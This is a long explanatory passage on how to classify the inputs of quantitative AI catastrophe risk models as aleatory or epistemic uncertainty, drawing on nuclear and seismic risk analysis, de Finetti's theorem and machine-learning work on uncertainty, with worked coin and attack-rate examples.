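# Deciding which inputs of AI catastrophe models are stochastic and which reflect ignorance

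## What an AI catastrophe model contains and the two kinds of uncertainty in it

A quantitative model of AI catastrophe turns estimates about AI systems and the people who use them into a probability of large-scale harm over some period, usually a year. The harm may come from people who misuse a system, say to break into a power grid or make a pathogen, or from a system that pursues goals nobody intended. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modeling as laying out the causal steps that lead from a source of danger to the harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. Developers and regulators can compare the result with the level of risk they are willing to tolerate.

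An input is any quantity the model needs to produce an estimate. Some inputs describe recurring events, such as the fraction of criminals' attempted attacks that succeed. Others seem to describe facts that are already settled but unknown, such as whether a particular trained system is misaligned, meaning that it is disposed to pursue ends its developers or users did not intend. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that combines both kinds. The formula multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. The first factor appears to concern a fact about a system, while the other two concern what people go on to do. It is easy to miss that the factors mean different things, because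 all three are numbers between 0 and 1 and can be multiplied regardless.

### A small model

The misuse half of the model below follows Murray and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI. They multiply the number of actors who attempt a given kind of attack, the attempts each actor makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Their companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses the same four factors. They separate the number of actors from the attempts per actor because AI could lead more people to try and let each attacker work faster. For most purposes, the product of these two factors, the attempt rate, is enough.

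A ransomware gang has to get into a network, run its code there, gain an administrator's rights and then collect the files worth stealing. Murray and colleagues estimate a probability for each step, but the model here uses one success rate for the whole chain. That rate also includes the AI system's contribution, so if the system has no relevant skill, the rate is about what attackers could have achieved unaided.

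The other half of the model covers loss of control, where there is no attacker and so no attempts to count. Instead of an attempt rate, it has a yes-or-no variable for whether the system is misaligned and a probability that a misaligned system does serious damage. Murray and colleagues mean their method to extend to loss of control, though they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, and they point out that loss of control has no AI-free baseline.

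| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| N | the number of misuse attempts that actually occur in a year |
| λ | the attempt rate: the expected number of attempts in a year |
| s | the success rate: the share of attempts that cause the harm in question |
| h | the average harm per successful attempt, in deaths or in money |
| M | 1 if the deployed system is misaligned, 0 if it is not |
| m | the analyst's degree of belief that M = 1 |
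| q | the probability that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe in a year of deployment |
| H | the average harm of such a catastrophe |

The expected harm in a year is then λsh + mqH. A model that reports only this sum cannot distinguish frequent small attacks from a small chance of something irreversible, so it is worth keeping the two branches separate for as long as possible. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each with a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. Kaplan and Garrick, both nuclear safety engineers, objected to "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

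Often the question is how likely it is that anything catastrophic happens at all. Suppose that attempts arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that each succeeds with probability s. The number of successes in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events, with mean λs. The chance of no success is exp(−λs). The chance that the system itself does no catastrophic harm is 1 − Mq, which is simply 1 when the system is not misaligned. If the branches do not influence each other, then

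P(at least one catastrophe in a year) = 1 − exp(−λs) × (1 − Mq).

These assumptions are convenient but untrue. For instance, Murray and colleagues concede that more actors would probably try if success became more likely, but their model leaves that link out.

The period a probability covers matters as much as the formula. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a "probability of harm" is ambiguous until someone names the event. The chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm differs greatly from the chance that some interaction does so during a year. In the small model, s applies to a single attempt and q to a year of deployment, so comparing them directly is a mistake.

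Suppose there are 50 attempts a year on average, one in a thousand succeeds, and a misaligned system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe within the year. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. The annual probability of catastrophe is then about 4.9% if the system is not misaligned and about 52% if it is. An analyst who gives misalignment a 10% chance will take the weighted average and report 9.6%. That is the right probability for a bet on next year, but it is not the system's risk under either hypothesis, and further study would move the estimate towards 4.9% or 52%.

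### Two coins

Coins give a simpler example of the same thing. An analyst has two coins and knows that coin A is fair. The analyst picked coin B blindly from a drawer of four identical-looking coins. Two of the four are fair, one lands heads 90% of the time, and one lands heads 10% of the time.

A bet on the next toss is worth the same with either coin. Coin A has a 50% chance of heads. For coin B, the analyst averages over the coins in the drawer and also gets 50%: ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.5.

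The two coins behave differently over ten tosses. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, for coin A. For coin B it is about 8.8%, some ninety times higher, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the analyst drew the coin that favours heads. Ten tails in a row is just as likely with coin B. Coin B's tosses are correlated because they all depend on which coin the analyst drew, and that was settled before the first toss.

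The coins also differ in whether a toss changes the probability of heads on the next one. After one head from coin A, the probability of another is still 50%. After one head from coin B, it is 66%, because the head is some evidence that the coin favours heads and strong evidence against it favouring tails. After ten heads in a row from coin B, it is about 90%.

Kaplan and Garrick used a coin to distinguish the probability of heads on the next toss from the share of heads in 10,000 tosses. The first is a single number. For the second, the analyst draws a curve showing how likely they think each possible share is. For coin A, the curve is one narrow spike around 50%. For coin B, it has spikes at 10%, 50% and 90%, with half the total probability in the middle one. Averaging over the curve gives the probability of heads on the next toss. That average is 50% for both coins, so an analyst who reports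 only the average hides the difference between them.

### The terms

A *frequency* is the share of repeated trials that have a given result, or the number of events per unit of time. Kaplan and Garrick treat it as a measurable quantity even when the trials are only imagined. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability, and it doesn't require repeated trials. Kaplan and Garrick define its scale using a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone with a credence of 0.632 that a horse will win tomorrow is as confident of that as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. They reserve the word "probability" for credence. In the small model, s is a frequency and m is a credence.

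A *parameter* is a number that determines how the chance events in a model behave. Coin A's parameter is 0.5. Coin B's parameter is an *unknown constant*, an input with one fixed value that the analyst does not know. It is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.1. M also appears to be an unknown constant for a given trained system.

*Aleatory uncertainty* is what the model treats as variation between repeated events, and it remains even when the analyst knows every parameter. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing a fact or a parameter, and information could reduce it. The uncertainty about coin A's next toss is entirely aleatory, while the uncertainty about coin B's next toss also includes epistemic uncertainty about the coin itself. Researchers disagree about whether the distinction lies in the world or in the modeler's choices. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, for example, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009)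 classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it.

The terms "aleatory", from the Latin for a dice game, and "epistemic", from the Greek for knowledge, come from engineers who had to estimate the risk of disasters that had rarely or never happened. Kaplan and Garrick built their "probability of frequency" framework partly in response to criticism of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of American nuclear plants. The two terms became common in earthquake analysis from the 1980s. American nuclear and energy bodies set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993, after two big studies had disagreed about the earthquake hazard at the same reactor sites. The committee preferred these terms because plainer words such as "uncertainty" already meant several things.

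SSHAC's *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis) also offers a thought experiment that helps with hard cases. The analyst imagines having thousands of years of earthquake records for a site. The epistemic uncertainty would shrink almost to nothing, but the strongest shaking in the coming year would still be a matter of chance. The AI equivalent is a very long log of misuse attempts under unchanging conditions. It would allow precise estimates of λ and s, but the number of attempts next year would still be uncertain. Nobody has such a log, and conditions change. Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic, because historical data are scarce, outsiders have limited access to the models, and developers do not design the inner workings of a trained system piece by piece. That seems right for the field as a whole, but it does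 not settle which kind of uncertainty each input has.

### Both kinds in one input

Some inputs have both kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses the example of a detector that gives false alarms. Its makers may not know how often it gives them, which is epistemic uncertainty that testing would reduce. Even with a good estimate of the rate, whether a false alarm sounds on a particular day is a matter of chance.

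The count of misuse attempts, N, works the same way. Suppose the attempt rate for some kind of attack is either 2 a year or 10 a year, and the analyst finds the two equally credible. The expected count is 6. If the analyst knew that the rate was 6, the count would still vary from year to year, and under the Poisson assumption its variance would also be 6. With the rate unknown, the variance of the analyst's forecast is the average of the rate plus the variance of the rate:

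Var(N) = E(λ) + Var(λ) = 6 + 16 = 22.

The 6 is aleatory and the 16 is epistemic. The difference is clearest at extreme counts. A year with no attempts has a probability of about 0.25% if the rate is 6, and about 6.8% if the rate is equally likely to be 2 or 10. Such a year would surprise the first analyst, while the second would mainly take it as evidence that the rate is 2.

SSHAC works through a similar example. An event happens on average either once in 100 years or once in 1,000, and the analyst gives the first hypothesis a credence of 0.4 and the second 0.6. The chance of at least one event in a century is about 63% on the first hypothesis and about 10% on the second. Weighting these by the credences gives 31%. This is the *predictive probability*, the single probability of an outcome after averaging over both kinds of uncertainty, and formal decision theory requires it. But the committee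 warns against reporting it alone when the epistemic part is large, because a high value that is quite unlikely to be true can dominate the average. A decision maker who sees both hypotheses, and not just the 31%, might also choose to wait and find out which is true.

How an analyst classifies the inputs of an AI catastrophe model affects three later steps. The first is adding up risk over many deployments, because a fixed fact that the deployments share can make them fail together, as with coin B's tosses. The second is handling causes of harm that the model omits, because an unforeseen cause may be a rare event that could happen in any year or a lasting flaw that is either present or absent. The third is updating the estimate as time passes without a catastrophe, because safe years are evidence about an unknown constant but not about a chance that the analyst already knows.

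## Whether the distinction is a fact about the world or a choice by the modeler

Professional risk analysts disagree about whether there is a correct way to sort a catastrophe model's inputs into those that are stochastic and those that reflect ignorance. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that structural engineers still dispute what a failure probability means after more than fifty years of using them. Some take it as the share of similar structures that will fail in a given period. Others take it as a degree of belief, or as a "nominal" figure that has meaning only relative to a model and the available observations. Opinions on aleatory and epistemic uncertainty divide in much the same way.

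### Realists, subjectivists and pragmatists

Realists hold that some chances exist whether or not anyone knows about them. A tritium atom has a 50% chance of decaying within about 12.3 years, and on this view it would have that chance in a universe without physicists. The philosopher David Lewis gave a classic account in a 1980 essay, "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance". Lewis believed in credences as well as chances and connected them with a rule called the Principal Principle:

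C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

Here C is a reasonable person's starting credence, and E is any evidence that bears on A only through A's chance. Someone who knows the chance of an event and has no inside information about the result should have a credence equal to that chance. Someone who doesn't know the chance should average over its possible values, as the analyst did with coin B, the one from the drawer.

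For Lewis, an event that has happened has a chance of 1, even if nobody has found out yet. He added in 1986 that a deterministic world would contain no chances other than 0 and 1. By that standard, coin tosses and phishing attacks are doubtful examples of chance, because it is unclear whether quantum randomness affects either. Engineers on the realist side usually apply a weaker standard. The National Academies, in their report on nuclear risk, treat the result of a fair coin toss as inherently random, with uncertainty that further study cannot reduce. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) give the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies, and engineers estimate its long-term statistics from a limited record. Li and colleagues conclude that the two uncertainties have different sources and "fundamentally different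 meanings".

Subjectivists hold that all probability is belief. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who developed this position from the 1930s, denied that probabilities exist in nature. Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001), in *Unknown Quantum States*, argue for the same view with a roulette wheel. An ordinary player gives each of the 37 numbers a probability of 1/37. A player who has measured the ball's speed and position can predict the result better, and so gives different probabilities for the same spin. Caves and colleagues think it is meaningless to ask which player's probabilities are the true ones. The decision analyst Robert Winkler applied this view to engineering in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment* (1996), where he wrote that "uncertainty is uncertainty" and that sorting it into types is questionable at a basic level. He granted that the types draw attention to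 real problems, such as how to structure a model and what information to gather, but preferred to address those problems directly.

Pragmatists keep the two labels but treat the choice between them as the modeler's. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen find the labels useful because they show which uncertainties more data or a better model could reduce. Stephen Hora, in a 1996 paper on eliciting probabilities from experts about hazardous waste, wrote that the right label depends on the purpose of the study, so the same quantity can be aleatory in one study and epistemic in another. For example, a study of a whole store of waste drums may treat corrosion as something that varies from drum to drum, while in a study of one drum, its corrosion is a single unknown number. Parry (1996), in *The characterization of uncertainty in Probabilistic Risk Assessments of complex systems*, holds that the need for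 both kinds of uncertainty depends as much on the modeler's choices as on the nature of the event.

### De Finetti's theorem

The small model's success rate, s, poses a problem for subjectivists because the analyst wants to treat it as a fixed number that nobody knows yet. Caves and colleagues call an "unknown probability" an oxymoron because, in their view, a probability is somebody's belief, and that person knows what it is. De Finetti's representation theorem shows how someone who denies that chances exist can still consistently treat s as the analyst wants.

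De Finetti's theorem assumes that the analyst judges a series of results to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If a series of misuse attempts is exchangeable, for example, success, success, failure is as likely as failure, success, success. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that for de Finetti exchangeability describes the analyst's information and makes no claim about what physically produces the results.

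Coin B shows that exchangeable events need not be independent. The sequence heads, heads, tails has a probability of 8.5%, as do the other two orders with one tail. Three heads in a row has a probability of 24.5%. If the coin were known to be fair, each of these sequences would have a probability of 12.5%.

Now suppose the analyst would make the same judgment about order however long the series became. De Finetti proved that the analyst's probabilities must then have the form

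P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ),

where each x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, k is the number of successes among the n attempts, and π is a probability distribution over values of θ between 0 and 1. The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if every attempt succeeds independently at the rate θ. The integral averages this over all possible rates. For coin B, π covers only the three possible biases, so the integral is a sum of three terms. For heads, heads, tails it is ½ × 0.125 + ¼ × 0.081 + ¼ × 0.009 = 0.085.

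An analyst who thinks only that the order of outcomes is irrelevant must bet like someone who believes in a fixed rate but is unsure of its value. The analyst must also be certain that the share of successes will approach a limit in the long run, while being unsure what that limit is. This limit takes the place of the realist's unknown chance. Fortini and Petrone illustrate the point with draws from an urn that holds an unknown mix of white and other balls. The urn has one mix, and π describes what the analyst doesn't know about it, even though the formula reads as if someone had picked the mix at random before the draws began.

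A different urn, known as Pólya's urn, shows how little the formula assumes about the mechanism. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) cites it as a famous case of events that are exchangeable without being independent. The urn starts with one white ball and one black, and each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same color. The probability of white, white, black is ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12, and that of white, black, white is ½ × ⅓ × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The probabilities are exactly those of a coin whose bias was picked at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. But the urn had no hidden bias at the start, since the early draws shifted its mix toward one color or the other. Someone who sees only the colors cannot tell this urn from such a coin, and does not need to in order to predict the next draw.

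The theorem also explains how people with different opinions can come to agree. Suppose two analysts judge the attempts exchangeable but start with different versions of π. As results come in, each updates by Bayes' rule, and both distributions concentrate around the observed share of successes. Caves and colleagues add the condition that neither analyst completely ruled out the relevant values at the start. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) uses the same result to answer the complaint that subjectivism lets people believe whatever they like. Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and the theorem makes it explicit, so others can challenge it.

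The assumption that attempts are interchangeable is often questionable. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so the order matters. Or the attempts may come from different kinds of groups, such as amateurs and state-backed teams, and be interchangeable only within each group. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability, and *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) notes that a similar theorem covers it. In the simplest version, each group has its own unknown rate. If the rates are related, the analyst can learn about one group from the other's results.

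*Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) points out that the theorem can also fail when the series is finite. Suppose an inspector knows that someone has tampered with exactly one of two AI models. The order of inspection doesn't matter, but finding that one model is compromised shows that the other is not. An unknown shared rate could not produce this pattern, because under such a rate a positive result never lowers the probability of the next one.

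### When the label changes and the world does not

A pseudorandom number generator is a good test of the pragmatist view. It is a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long string of zeros and ones that looks like a record of coin tosses. Uncertainty about the same string depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knows neither the seed nor the program will treat each digit as a fair toss and call the uncertainty aleatory, while someone who knows both can calculate every digit in advance. A third observer knows the program and knows that the seed is one of about 4.3 billion numbers. Each digit rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after 40 digits usually only the true one is left. This observer's uncertainty was entirely epistemic from the start, and every digit depended on the same unknown.

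In 1997, a National Research Council panel reviewed SSHAC's advice to keep the two kinds of uncertainty strictly apart. The panel's *Treatment of Uncertainty* compares two ways to model earthquakes in the eastern United States. An analyst can treat them as random events that are equally likely anywhere in a zone, or can represent individual faults whose number, position and state of stress are uncertain. Little is known about those faults, so the average hazard comes out about the same. But the model with faults contains far more epistemic uncertainty, because it replaces chance with facts about the ground that nobody has measured.

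SSHAC had conceded much of this, calling the division "somewhat arbitrary" and citing de Finetti among those who think all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The panel went further and concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is epistemic.

Whether uncertainty is classed as aleatory or epistemic can depend on whether the system can get more information. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the example of a chatbot that has to answer a question without enough detail from the user. The uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible if the chatbot has only the conversation so far, but reducible if it can ask a follow-up question. The post takes this idea from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who describe aleatory uncertainty becoming epistemic when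 a new way of learning becomes available.

A realist can reply that none of these cases involved real chance. The seed determined the digits, and perhaps the state of the crust determined the earthquake. That reply seems fair, but by the same standard hardly anything in a misuse model would count as aleatory, since an attacker's success also depends on facts about software and people that someone could in principle discover. The analyst would still have to decide which of those facts to represent and which to treat as noise.

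The pragmatist view has a weakness too. Suppose an insurer has to price a policy on ten tosses of coin B, and nobody may examine or toss the coin beforehand. The insurer sees no way to reduce the uncertainty about the coin, so by the pragmatist criterion that uncertainty is aleatory. The insurer might then naturally treat each toss as an independent 50% chance, and so underestimate the chance of ten heads in a row by a factor of about ninety. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that a modeler who mischaracterizes the uncertainty may miss this. But the pragmatist criterion doesn't prevent the mistake, because it classifies uncertainty only by whether the modeler expects to reduce it.

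### What relabeling does to a result

Labels may be partly a matter of choice, and the choice can change a model's median probability without changing its average. Suppose one analyst gives a site a 10% chance of a damaging earthquake in the next fifty years and treats all of it as chance. A second analyst thinks it 20% likely that the site has a fault, which would have a 50% chance of slipping and causing such an earthquake in that time, and assumes that there will be no earthquake without the fault. The average is 10% in both models, but the median is 10% in the first and zero in the second, because the second analyst thinks it 80% likely that the fault isn't there.

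The National Research Council panel objected to SSHAC's method for this reason. SSHAC wanted to show decision makers a spread of hazard curves, including the median, to represent the epistemic uncertainty. The panel pointed out that a choice between legitimate models can move all of those curves without changing the average, so a decision based on the median would depend on an essentially arbitrary choice. To make the same point, the panel argued that a rational person would accept the same bet on a coin just before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, and just after it, when the coin has landed but is still covered.

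The panel, citing work by the engineer Daniele Veneziano, held that a decision should rest on the average hazard alone only if that average is unlikely to change during the life of the project. If new research might change it, the decision should take that into account, because an owner who learns that the hazard is above the legal limit may have to pay for an expensive refit, but gains little from learning that it is lower than expected. A company that might have to withdraw an AI system after a bad test result is in a similar position. The panel's coin example also covers only a single bet, whereas several bets on coin B tend to win or lose together.

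Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested relabeling directly in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*. They used a model of a weld in the cooling system of a nuclear reactor. Hot water and stress can start a crack in the weld, and as the crack grows, the pressure needed to burst the pipe falls. The model's output was the pressure at which the pipe would burst after sixty years of operation.

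They ran the model with eight different sets of labels for a dozen inputs. One set labeled every input aleatory, another labeled every input epistemic, and others labeled only certain stresses or exponents epistemic. Seven of the eight cases changed only the labels and kept each input's probability distribution the same. The eighth treated two inputs as random draws from distributions whose parameters were uncertain. Every case used a two-loop simulation, which draws the epistemic inputs in an outer loop and the aleatory ones in an inner loop. With 3,000 draws in each loop, each case produced nine million burst pressures.

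When Unwin and colleagues pooled all nine million results, labeling inputs as stochastic or as reflecting ignorance made almost no difference. The share of runs in which a crack started within sixty years stayed between 96.17% and 96.26% in the seven comparable cases. Unwin and colleagues acknowledge that this might seem trivial, since pooling removes the labels.

The other outputs did shift. Unwin and colleagues calculated the average burst pressure for each outer draw, then found the level that this average would exceed with 95% probability, as a cautious regulator might. That level varied by more than 30 megapascals between cases, about twice the pipe's normal operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. Low percentiles of the burst pressure also moved, although they were harder to compare because about 17% of the simulated pipes had already cracked through and had a burst pressure of zero.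 They concluded that anyone who believes in the distinction needs a more consistent and defensible basis for drawing it. They used one simplified model with rough input distributions, so the size of the shift may not carry over to other models.

Coin B shows why the shift occurs. If a two-loop simulation treats the coin's bias as epistemic, the program picks a coin once and tosses it many times before picking another. The analyst can then be 95% sure only that the chance of heads is at least 10%. If the bias is aleatory, the program picks a new coin before every toss, so the chance of heads is 50% in every run of the outer loop, and the analyst is sure of it. The two programs simulate different games, because changing the label changes the assumption about which tosses share a coin, even though the list of possible coins stays the same.

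Hora's point about the purpose of the study also applies to the weld. It makes sense to treat the weld's internal stress as aleatory if the question is about many welds with different stresses, and as epistemic if it is about one weld whose stress nobody has measured. University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* blames arbitrary labeling for the trouble and recommends always putting the basic uncertain variables in the inner loop and the uncertain parameters of their distributions in the outer loop. This rule makes results consistent, but it assumes that a basic variable takes a new value in every case, and the stress in one particular weld doesn't.

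### Contradictory definitions in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers adopted the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to describe how far they could trust a model's predictions. They often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Since 2025, several of them have argued that the usual definitions are inconsistent with one another.

An example in the ICLR post fits the misalignment variable M well. A learner has narrowed an unknown down to two possibilities, θ = 0 and θ = 1, which make opposite predictions. One common definition measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, so the uncertainty is as high as it can be. Another measures it by how many hypotheses remain, so with only two left it is close to zero. A third depends on how much training data lies near the case in question, and gives no fixed answer. An analyst undecided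 between "misaligned" and "not misaligned" could therefore correctly calculate either very high or very low epistemic uncertainty, depending on the definition.

How much uncertainty counts as aleatory also depends on how the modeler defines it. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Researchers who define aleatory uncertainty as whatever the best model of a given type cannot remove will count that error as aleatory. Others will call it epistemic, because a better type of model would remove it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that this kind of bias makes widely used methods for separating the two overestimate aleatory uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. For a safety case, that is the dangerous direction of error, since it makes ignorance look like noise that nobody could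 have reduced. Mucsányi and colleagues, cited in the ICLR post, tested twelve estimation methods and found that in every one, the supposedly separate estimates of the two uncertainties rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

The most precise objection is a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty and the usual mathematical measure of it cannot both be right. Suppose a system operates in two settings, and a hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, determines what happens in the second but has no effect in the first. If all the data come from the first setting, more of the same data will never reveal the switch's position, though a single observation in the second setting would. The measure classes this uncertainty as entirely epistemic. The definition counts only uncertainty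 that more training data would remove, so under it this uncertainty is not epistemic at all.

Young proposes that anyone who calls uncertainty reducible or irreducible should also say which data someone can collect. More data from the same setting reduces some epistemic uncertainty, but some shrinks only with data from another setting. Other cases fall in between, such as when one observation in a thousand comes from the other setting and the analyst needs about a thousand observations before learning much. This is less of a problem for Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, because they allowed for new data and better models in general. Young also credits them with recognizing that the labels depend on the model.

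Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have too many meanings. They would start from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the loss the decision maker expects even after making the best available choice, and the reducible part is how much a particular set of new data is expected to lower that loss. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) proposes a further category for doubts about whether the model has the right variables. These doubts need separate treatment because relabeling the existing inputs cannot resolve them.

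### Three questions to put to any input

An analyst can get most of the benefit of the distinction by asking what repeats, which cases share the same value, and what information would resolve the uncertainty. Suppose a company puts one filter in front of ten products to block requests for help with cyberattacks, and a risk model needs the probability that a malicious request gets through.

An input has a frequency to estimate only if the thing it describes repeats. Malicious requests repeat, so it makes sense to talk about the share that get past the filter. The company designed the filter only once, so any probability in the model about its design can only be a credence.

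Ten products that use the same filter share one unknown value, because if the filter lets through any request in a certain rare format, all ten have that flaw. If separate teams had built ten filters, there would be ten unknown values. De Finetti's partial exchangeability suits cases in between, such as ten filters trained on the same examples, whose weaknesses would be related but not identical.

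The analyst should name the data that would settle the question, as Young recommends. One deliberate test of the rare format would expose the flaw, while millions of ordinary requests might never use that format and so provide no evidence about it. The analyst should also consider whether anyone is likely to run that test before the decision, or soon enough afterwards to change it.

Realists and subjectivists about chance may disagree about what repeats, since a realist looks for a physical process and a subjectivist only for cases that seem alike. They may also disagree about which questions information could settle in principle. They have much less room to disagree about which cases share a value, because the answer changes which bets they should accept.

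Suppose an analyst gives each of two of the company's products a 10% probability of a serious breach this year, and a ticket pays $100 if both have one. If the breaches are independent, the ticket is worth $1. If each product has a breach exactly when the shared filter has the flaw, either both have one or neither does, and the ticket is worth $10. In the second case, the realist, the subjectivist and the pragmatist all value the ticket at $10. The realist says that one fact about the filter causes both breaches, the subjectivist says that news of a breach in one product should raise the credence in a breach in the other, and the pragmatist says that a model without this link will misprice the ticket.

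Whether the two products share an uncertainty depends on what the analyst already knows. Once someone has confirmed the flaw or ruled it out, it no longer links the products in the analyst's estimates, and any remaining uncertainty may be independent. A realist and a subjectivist with the same information should also agree on when the link disappears. Both can ask the engineers who installed the filter whether the two products run the same one.

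## Misuse attempts and attacker success as frequencies

The attempt rate λ and the success rate s are the inputs in the small model that can most plausibly be treated as frequencies. Attempts to break into hospital networks, for example, happen repeatedly, and an observer can count both the attempts and the successes. But an analyst may know very little about either rate, and both can shift because attackers change their behavior when their odds of success change.

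### From an attempt rate to a count

The Poisson distribution suits attempts when a great many people could make one and few of them do. Suppose 10,000 people have the means to try some kind of attack, and each has a 0.5% chance of trying it in a given year, whatever the others do. The expected number of attempts is 50, and the probability of exactly n attempts is very nearly

P(N = n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!, with λ = 50.

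The variance is also 50, so the standard deviation is about 7. In roughly 19 years out of 20, there will be between 36 and 64 attempts, even though λ never changes.

An analyst who doesn't know λ needs a distribution over its possible values, and the usual choice is the gamma distribution. It covers all positive numbers and has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which give it a mean of *a*/*b* and a variance of *a*/*b*². Analysts use it mostly because it is convenient, though their actual uncertainty may not have this shape. It is easy to combine with the Poisson formula, and its parameters are easy to interpret. The analyst knows roughly as much as someone who started with no idea of the rate and then saw *a* attempts in *b* years.

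As in the earlier example with rates of 2 and 10, the variance of the count is the average rate plus the variance of the rate:

Var(N) = a/b + a/b².

The first term is the variance due to chance, and the second is the variance due to ignorance of the rate. Suppose the analyst's best guess of the rate is 50 attempts a year, with a standard deviation of 25. Then a is 4 and b is 0.08, which is equivalent to having seen four attempts in 29 days. The variance of the count is 50 + 625 = 675, and ignorance accounts for 93% of it. The chance of more than 100 attempts in the year is about 4.6%. If the analyst knew the rate was 50, that chance would be less than one in a billion.

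With rare events the proportions reverse, at least over a single year. Suppose an analyst expects a kind of attack once in twenty years on average, with a = 0.5 and b = 10 (also illustrative numbers). This analyst is far less sure of the rate, in proportion to its size, than the previous one. Yet the variance of next year's count is 0.05 + 0.005, so ignorance contributes only 9%, and the chance of at least one attack next year is 4.7%, against 4.9% if the rate were known. Ignorance matters much more over twenty years, when the chance of no attack is 37% with a known rate and 58% with the uncertain one. An analyst who checks only the one-year forecast could easily miss this difference.

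The gamma formula also doesn't specify whether the rate is an unknown constant or takes a new value each year. Both assumptions give the same forecast for one year. For the total over ten years, the first analyst's standard deviation is about 251 attempts if one unknown rate applies throughout, and about 82 if each year has its own. The constant rate gives a wider spread because a mistake about it affects all ten years, while rates that vary by year partly cancel out.

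Past counts may not show which assumption is right, because attempts also come in clusters. Suppose an average of ten gangs are active in a year, and each makes exactly five attempts. The mean is still 50, but the variance is 250, even though every parameter is known. Clustering is another reason to separate the number of actors from the attempts per actor, as SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does. Its nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about how AI would change those two quantities, and the damage per attack, than about how it would change probabilities of success. Part of this difference arises because probabilities are capped at 1 and the number of attackers is not, but it still suggests that the attempt rate should have a wide distribution.

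### Where there is almost nothing to count

There are many recorded cybercrimes but hardly any recorded mass-casualty biological attacks, and an analyst has to decide which of the few incidents belong in the reference class. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, so they count as a biological attack but not as a mass-casualty one. If the chosen class contains no attacks in fifty years, that record is easily consistent with a rate of one per century or one per thousand years. Even at six per century, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none.

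Without a record, analysts turn to expert elicitation. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step from a group's decision to attack to the casualties. Dozens of bioweapons experts supplied the probabilities, including how likely terrorists were to choose a given target or pathogen.

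A National Research Council committee reviewed this work in 2008, in the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Five of its members summarized their objections in a journal commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They complain that the experts assessed terrorists' decisions as they would an earthquake or a reactor failure. But terrorists look for the weapon and target that best serve their aims, given the obstacles they can see.

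### The objection that attackers choose

Parnell and colleagues use September 11 to illustrate the problem. Before the attacks, experts using the DHS method would have assigned a small probability that Al-Qaeda would choose the World Trade Center and another that it would use planes as weapons. The product would have been tiny, so the risk would have looked insignificant.

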